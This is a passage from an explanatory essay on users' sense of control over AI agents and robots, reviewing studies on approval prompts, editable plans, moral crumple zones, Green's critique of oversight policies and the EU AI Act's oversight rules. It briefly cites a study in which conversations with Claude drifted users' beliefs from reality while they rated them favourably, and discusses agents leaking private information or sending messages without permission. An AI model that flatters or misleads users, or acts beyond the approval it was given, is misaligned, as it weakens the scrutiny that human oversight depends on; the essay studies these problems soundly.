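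A small amount of control is therefore useful when it leads people to rely on software that is better than they are. The same reaction could do harm if the agent is less reliable. A family that can pick the time of day and the type of ticket may feel comfortable leaving the rest to the agents, even though neither choice would correct the date. The experiments measured choices and satisfaction rather than the sense of control itself, and participants had at most a $5 bonus at stake.

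### Help that pushes back

In *SoftNash*, Inui and Ryu (2025) measured the feeling of control directly. Twelve people used a stylus to follow a moving point for 60 seconds at a time, while a robotic device pushed their hand towards it. Everyone tried eight levels of help, from rigid guidance to none.

The researchers adjusted how readily the device gave way with a single number, τ. In simplified form, the device chooses the force u that minimises

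q × e² + r × u² + τ × (u − αh)².

Here e is the tracking error, h is the person's own command, α scales that command, and q and r set how much error and effort count. When τ is zero, the person's command has no effect in the formula. As τ grows, the penalty for departing from that command increases, so the device follows it more closely.

| Level of help | Sense of agency, from 1 to 7 | NASA-TLX workload, out of 100 | Tracking error |
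|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid guidance | 2.05 | 44.0 | About 9 mm |
| τ = 2 | 5.39 | 26.8 | About 9 mm |
| τ = 5 | 5.66 | 44.7 | About 11 mm |
| τ = 8 | 6.18 | 57.8 | About 14 mm |
| No help | 6.37 | 65.0 | About 15 mm |

Softening the guidance to τ = 2 more than doubled people's sense of agency with no measurable loss of accuracy, and workload was lowest at that level. Softening it further raised the sense of agency only a little, while errors and workload grew. People felt most in control with no help, but they also did worst and found the task hardest. Designing only to maximise the sense of agency would therefore mean removing the help.

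These numbers won't transfer directly to software agents. The device updated its force about 1,000 times a second, so participants could feel a disagreement as it happened. Users of a software agent may notice a disagreement only when they see the result. The closest equivalent is probably an agent that reverses the user's changes, for example by putting the wrong slot back after the parent has corrected it. This would probably weaken the sense of control too, but the experiment didn't test it.

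### Who directs the machine

The sense of control may also depend on who else is involved. For Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, 21 people at an American university read descriptions of four household robots and rated how much agency they would feel with each. The researchers' statistical model gives these ratings:

| How the robot works | Predicted sense of agency, out of 5 |
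|---|---|
| The user steers it by remote control | 3.4 |
| It acts alone, following what the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts alone, following the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it by remote control | 1.4 |

Involving a third party, which could be the manufacturer, lowered the rating by 2.0 points, while having the robot act alone lowered it by 0.9. Acting alone made a clear difference when the user directed the robot, but almost none when somebody else did. People who said they trusted the third party gave ratings about 1.25 points higher.

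Participants wanted more control when a task seemed riskier. Most participants who stressed that watering plants or fetching mail was low-risk preferred a robot that acted alone. When the task was preparing a snack for a child with allergies, participants overwhelmingly preferred to steer the robot themselves.

None of the participants used these robots, and all were under 35, so the survey is weak evidence of how people would feel after months with a real one. Software agents nearly always involve a third party, the company that trains the model and can quickly change the product. If the survey's result carries over to these agents, asking for approval more often might do little for the user's sense of control.

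Letting users write their own rules might make them feel more in control, since participants felt more agency with a robot they had taught. But in Yan's experiment with permission rules, the people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. A design that makes people feel more in charge could therefore protect them less.

### What users of software agents report

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on software agents. The researchers asked 450 people in the United States for personal information, including details they wanted to keep private. An agent then wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Some people approved every message, some approved only those that a detector had flagged as sensitive, and the rest could only watch.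 The agent had all of a person's information, only the non-sensitive part, or none.

People who approved only the flagged messages felt more control than those who approved every message, by about half a point on the questionnaire (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). Yet they had less formal power, because the agent sent its other messages without asking. The researchers suggest that constant approval tires people and shifts responsibility onto them, whereas asking them at a risky moment supports a decision they want to make.

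The same group was also slightly better at recognising when the agent had revealed private information (68%, compared with 62% of those who approved everything and 58% of those who only watched). All the groups had the same warning system, so its presence doesn't explain the difference. But each group had only about 150 people, so chance could easily explain a gap of six percentage points.

The extra feeling of control was also only partly justified. The detector missed about 16% of the messages that disclosed sensitive information, and an agent that asks only about flagged messages would send those messages without permission. More than a third of the people whose agents had access to everything didn't recognise that a leak had occurred, so a button to block the message would not have helped them.

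People can also value a control without using it. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 people built or analysed spreadsheets with two versions of an agent. One started work immediately, while the other first asked questions and showed an editable plan. Only two people edited the plan on the screen, yet 14 spoke positively about being able to. Most preferred the version with the plan, but the finished spreadsheets were similar, and people were about equally satisfied with them.

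Some of that preference may have come from the agent's questions, since participants answered 88 of the 99 it asked. They also spent fewer turns refining the spreadsheet when the agent had planned it first. The researchers gave a longer tutorial for the planning version. They work for Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel.

A user can also be happy with a result without feeling in control. In a survey of 153 chatbot users, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports average satisfaction of 4.22 and perceived control of 3.33. The two were only moderately related, so a company that measures only satisfaction may miss a loss of control. The survey covered chatbots, though, and conversations with a chatbot usually carry less risk than an agent's actions.

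In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better sign of how well they had supervised the agent than their confidence, which was high whether or not they had fixed a hidden flaw. Sixteen participants caught one hidden flaw and missed another, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points out of 5 more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person with themselves, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't do more checking than others.

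### When feeling in control helps, and when it misleads

Kumar and colleagues argue that a control that makes people more confident without improving their results still has value, because it improves the experience of working with the agent. Dietvorst and colleagues offer a more practical reason, which is that people who can't change anything may reject a tool that would help them. Feeling in control may also have benefits beyond the task, since Yang and colleagues cite research linking a stronger sense of control to better health in older adults.

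The counterargument is that a comfortable user may stop looking for problems. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which some users' beliefs, values or actions drifted from reality, yet those users rated the conversations favourably. They conclude that an interaction can feel helpful while weakening the scepticism and self-monitoring that oversight needs. A parent who feels in control may likewise see less reason to insist on refundable tickets.

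Much depends on whether the control works. The plan editor in the spreadsheet study worked, so people who left it alone could still use it later. A button that does nothing only reassures its users, who might give up real protection because of it. That would be hard to defend even if they enjoyed the product more.

The harder case is a working control that people don't know when to use, such as a "Cancel" button beside a ticket purchase that looks right. Feeling in control does little harm if the tickets are refundable, but it becomes a hazard if the family accepts nonrefundable tickets because the button is there. None of these studies tested whether people drop other precautions when they feel in control, so the size of this danger is unknown.

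### The moral crumple zone

People can wrongly hold somebody responsible who had limited control over an automated system. Elish (2019) calls such cases "moral crumple zones" in the paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

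One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions, and they made fatal mistakes. Blaming only the pilots ignores how the automation had shaped both the situation they faced and how much practice they had in handling it.

An approval prompt can put an agent's user in a similar position. If the parent taps "Allow" on a prompt that reads "Museum tickets, Saturday, $120", the company has a record of the parent's permission and can hold the parent responsible, even though its prompt left out the full date. People may readily accept such blame. Some participants in the robot survey felt that deciding to buy and use a robot would make them responsible for it, even if it acted alone or somebody else operated it.

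The idea doesn't excuse every user. A developer who turned off approvals and gave an agent access to a live database had real control over the risk before the task began. The term fits better when someone else decided what the user would see, how long they would have to respond and what the button would do.

### Green's critique and the case for oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 policies and finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

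Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Mitchell and colleagues share much of this diagnosis but defend human oversight as necessary. A flexible agent can take more sequences of actions than anyone could list in advance, and they argue that testing such agents thoroughly is too expensive for most organisations that deploy them. Somebody therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it works. They think oversight can work if that person has the necessary skill, wants to do the job well and has an employer who rewards careful review. They also point out that better-aligned models would make oversight unnecessary only with advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

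A defender could add that even a weak check prevents some harm. If a reviewer catches one dangerous action in seven, that is one fewer to repair. Green would answer that agencies use the reviewer's presence to justify a system they might otherwise have rejected, rather than treating the reviewer as a small extra.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what organisations do after they add a reviewer. In Anthropic's test, people approved 86% of dangerous commands, which supports Green's claim that human checks often fail, at least for approval prompts. The test doesn't show that companies use those checks as cover. Green's argument is also strongest when the system harms people who had no say in its use, such as applicants for public benefits. It applies less to the museum family, who chose their agents and could stop using them.

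### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. To the extent appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
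- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

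The high-risk category includes many systems for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, as well as AI that is a safety component in certain regulated products. It doesn't include buying museum tickets or ordinary coding. An agent that screened job applicants would normally be covered.

These requirements don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

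Article 14 goes beyond the formal power to intervene, because an overseer who understands a system and its weaknesses is more likely to override it in time. But it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks contain little about whether people can realistically meet such demands at each decision.

Suppose a hiring agent rejects 500 applicants a day, and one recruiter can override any of its decisions. Spending one minute on each rejection would take more than eight hours. Even if the provider supplied every tool on the list, the recruiter wouldn't have time to read the applications properly. The employer's duty to provide the necessary support could reasonably include enough time or more reviewers. Without either, the recruiter would have the formal power to correct every wrongful rejection, and might be blamed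 for any they missed.
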